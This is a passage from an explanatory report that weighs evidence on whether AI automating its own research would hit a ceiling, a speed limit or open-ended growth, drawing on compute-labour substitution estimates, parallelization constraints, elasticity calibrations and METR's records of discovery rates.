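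Even a precise value of r would describe the loop only at its present level, because r falls to zero at a ceiling. Eth and Davidson see no reason why the ceiling for a given amount of hardware should be just above human ability. They point out that humans are probably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, and are unlikely to be the cleverest possible.

### When computing power holds research back

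Researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and software improvements don't produce more chips. How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace extra computing. Economists often describe such a trade-off with this formula:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power and L is research labour, all set to 1 at the start. The exponent ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, the inputs are complements, so more of one can't fully make up for a shortage of the other.

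Suppose K stays at 1 and ρ is −0.2. As labour (L) grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and the rate of progress (Y) approaches (½)^(−5), which is 32. Unlimited labour therefore speeds progress up only about thirtyfold. A thousand times as much labour speeds it up about tenfold, and a hundred thousand times as much about twentyfold.

The thirtyfold maximum limits how fast software can improve, but not how good it can become. It has the same effect on Jones's equation as a fixed number of researchers, so software keeps improving.

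Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson, discusses how far to trust the formula. Estimates of ρ from the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, implying a maximum speed-up of 2 to 100 times. But these estimates usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also account for adding workers, but not for making workers smarter or faster.

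Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. A sceptic can object that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative. Davidson replies that the number of these experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet progress did not slow. He thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He tentatively estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could produce a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year.

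### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace researchers with computing. They collected 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. Computing had become much cheaper relative to wages, so if companies can easily make this substitution, they should have responded by buying far more computing per employee.

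Whitfill and Wu expressed this response as an elasticity, the percentage change in computing per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to computing prices. The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The ρ of −0.2 in the example corresponds to an elasticity of 0.83.

One study's basic model estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour at 2.58, so they looked like easy substitutes. Its other model counted experiments near the size of the largest models, which use more computing as those models grow, and gave an estimate of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

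The two models have opposite implications for a software explosion. If the inputs are substitutes, an explosion requires only high enough returns to research. If they are complements, an explosion requires past improvements to make new ones so much easier that a constant number of human researchers could have started it. Whitfill and Wu consider this second condition fairly implausible.

The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of the computing used for training. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although one of the models is meant to measure the effect of changing that number. Their staff numbers also include people who don't do research.

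### Steps that have to happen in order

Adding researchers may not speed up research, even if they have plenty of computers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. Engineers won't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many join the team, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and start again. Better tools could shorten these steps or let people do more of them at once, but developing the tools takes research too.

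The result depends on how quickly those tools improve. If they keep up with the supply of researchers, the usual calculation with r still holds. If they improve more slowly than the supply of researchers grows, but faster than the technology itself, an explosion happens later. If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth keep accelerating.

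An r above 1 does not establish that an explosion would follow, although in Trammell's model an r below 1 still rules one out if inputs are fixed. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem and a fixed time to solve it. The team size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work would show how many agents the current tools can support. Repeating the test with better tools would show how fast that number rises as tools improve. Researchers have barely studied this.

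### Measuring the loop link by link

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, break the AI loop into three links:

1. How much faster algorithms improve when research effort rises, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. This is the returns to research.
2. How much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.
3. How much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

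The method is to measure each of the three links as an elasticity and multiply the elasticities together. If the product is above 1, AI progress keeps speeding up even with no growth in staff or hardware.

The calculation uses 1 for the returns to research, because algorithms' efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. It uses 6.5 for the effect of algorithms on capability, with capability measured on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The link from capability to research effort must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra ECI point must add more than about 15% to research effort.

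The best available comparison suggests that each point adds less than the threshold requires. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive, which is about 9% a point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high, but they also say that the effect per point seems to be growing.

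Two of the paper's authors call this calibration "very loose" in a METR note. Changing one input can reverse its result. The paper also cites an estimate that the efficiency of AI software has been improving tenfold a year rather than threefold. With that figure, returns would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the reported 9%. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research inputs have been growing faster than the paper assumes, returns are lower and the threshold is higher.

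The loop can also accelerate for a while and then stall if AI improves only part of the process. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. AlphaEvolve sped up one operation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by only 1%. The operation must have taken up about 5% of that time, so making it instantaneous could save no more than that. A low ceiling on one component is weak evidence of a low ceiling on the whole system, since AI may also start to improve the other components.

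Much of the missing information is inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish:

- how much computing they use to train each model, which would show how fast algorithms are improving
- how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers
- what share of technical advances AI produces

They found no data on spending to run AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu took research computing to be a third of training computing, but Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs used 10%. The size of the ratio wouldn't affect Whitfill and Wu's results if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

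The most informative test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing. As a cheap substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Tests of AI systems working alone are harder to interpret. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) warns that agents may do well on textbook problems but be unable to improve algorithms that experts have already optimised heavily.

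### Are discoveries speeding up?

Researchers can also look for the loop's effects in public records of discoveries. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) compared discovery rates in software security, mathematics and algorithm design.

The clearest acceleration was in the disclosure of security flaws. Developers of the file-transfer program cURL disclosed 9 in 2025 and 36 in less than half of 2026. For the encryption library OpenSSL, the number rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. In mathematics, AI had helped solve three problems from well-known older lists, and the number of new combinatorics papers per month roughly doubled between January and July. METR judged that mathematics had probably accelerated but found the value of the extra work hard to measure.

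METR found no clear acceleration in seven records of algorithm improvement. For example, the chess program Stockfish had been gaining about 50 Elo points a year since 2013. In a public contest to train a small language model quickly, only five improvements were credited to AI. METR found this puzzling because AI systems had recently done well on several optimisation problems. One possible explanation is that companies were keeping their best algorithms secret.

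These records show how many discoveries were made but not how much was spent on each. The jump in security flaws found may reflect far more spending on the search, in which case it would be weak evidence about returns. The jump could also end soon in any one program, since a program that nobody changes contains a limited number of flaws.

Another of METR's records shows that it can be hard to tell whether progress is near its limit, even when theory provides a bound. The number of operations needed to multiply two large n × n matrices grows roughly as n raised to some power, which can't be less than 2 because the answer alone has n² entries. The best proven value of that power fell from 2.81 in 1969 to 2.38 in 1990, then by less than 0.005 over the next 34 years. Progress may have slowed because mathematicians are close to the true minimum, or because they need a new method to get from 2.37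 to 2.

### What would distinguish a ceiling from a speed limit

Falling returns don't prove that there is a ceiling, although they are the most obvious sign of one. If performance rises by one unit each time cumulative research grows tenfold, returns fall towards zero, but performance still eventually passes any given level.

Spending patterns could help identify a speed limit. If companies spend efficiently and ρ is −0.2, a thousandfold increase in AI labour would raise computing's share of research spending from 50% to 80%. If the inputs were substitutes, computing's share would fall. A rising share of spending on an input the loop can't produce would therefore be an early sign that the loop is about to slow down.

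Comparisons of the work needed per improvement also require care, because newer AI systems usually work on harder improvements than earlier ones did. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes asking whether each system can make a comparable improvement with less work than its predecessor. The paper also notes that progress can speed up in calendar time even as the work per improvement rises, if enough extra work happens in parallel.

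Generation time is the most direct sign of a speed limit, but companies can trade it against performance. Eth and Davidson give the example of a 30-fold gain in training efficiency, which a company could use to cut training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model.

| Measurement | Near ceiling | Speed limit | Open-ended growth | Evidence so far | Still undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
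| Trend in returns r | Falls towards zero, whatever the inputs | Stays positive, but extra researchers stop adding speed | Stays positive as new methods replace old ones | Rough averages of 0.8 to 3.5 for software related to AI | The trend, and the value with fixed hardware |
| Generation time | May shorten, but each cycle adds less | Stops shortening | May level off, but gains continue | Training takes months; the full loop is poorly documented | How short the slowest necessary step can get |
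| Cost per equal percentage improvement | Rises beyond any budget at a finite level | May stay affordable, but money can't buy more speed | May rise, but resources keep up | Rising in chips, crops, medicine and most firms studied | Whether costs rise without limit at some finite level |
| Share of spending on inputs the loop can't produce | No clear pattern | Rises as AI labour becomes abundant | Stays stable or falls | Partial figures for staff and experiments | Spending on AI researchers, and whether computing can replace them |
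| Arrival of new methods | Rarer, with gains that add up to a finite total | Continues, but no faster | Continues, with gains that have no finite total | By August 2026, faster for security flaws, probably faster in mathematics, no clear change in algorithms | Cost and importance of each discovery, and what companies keep secret |
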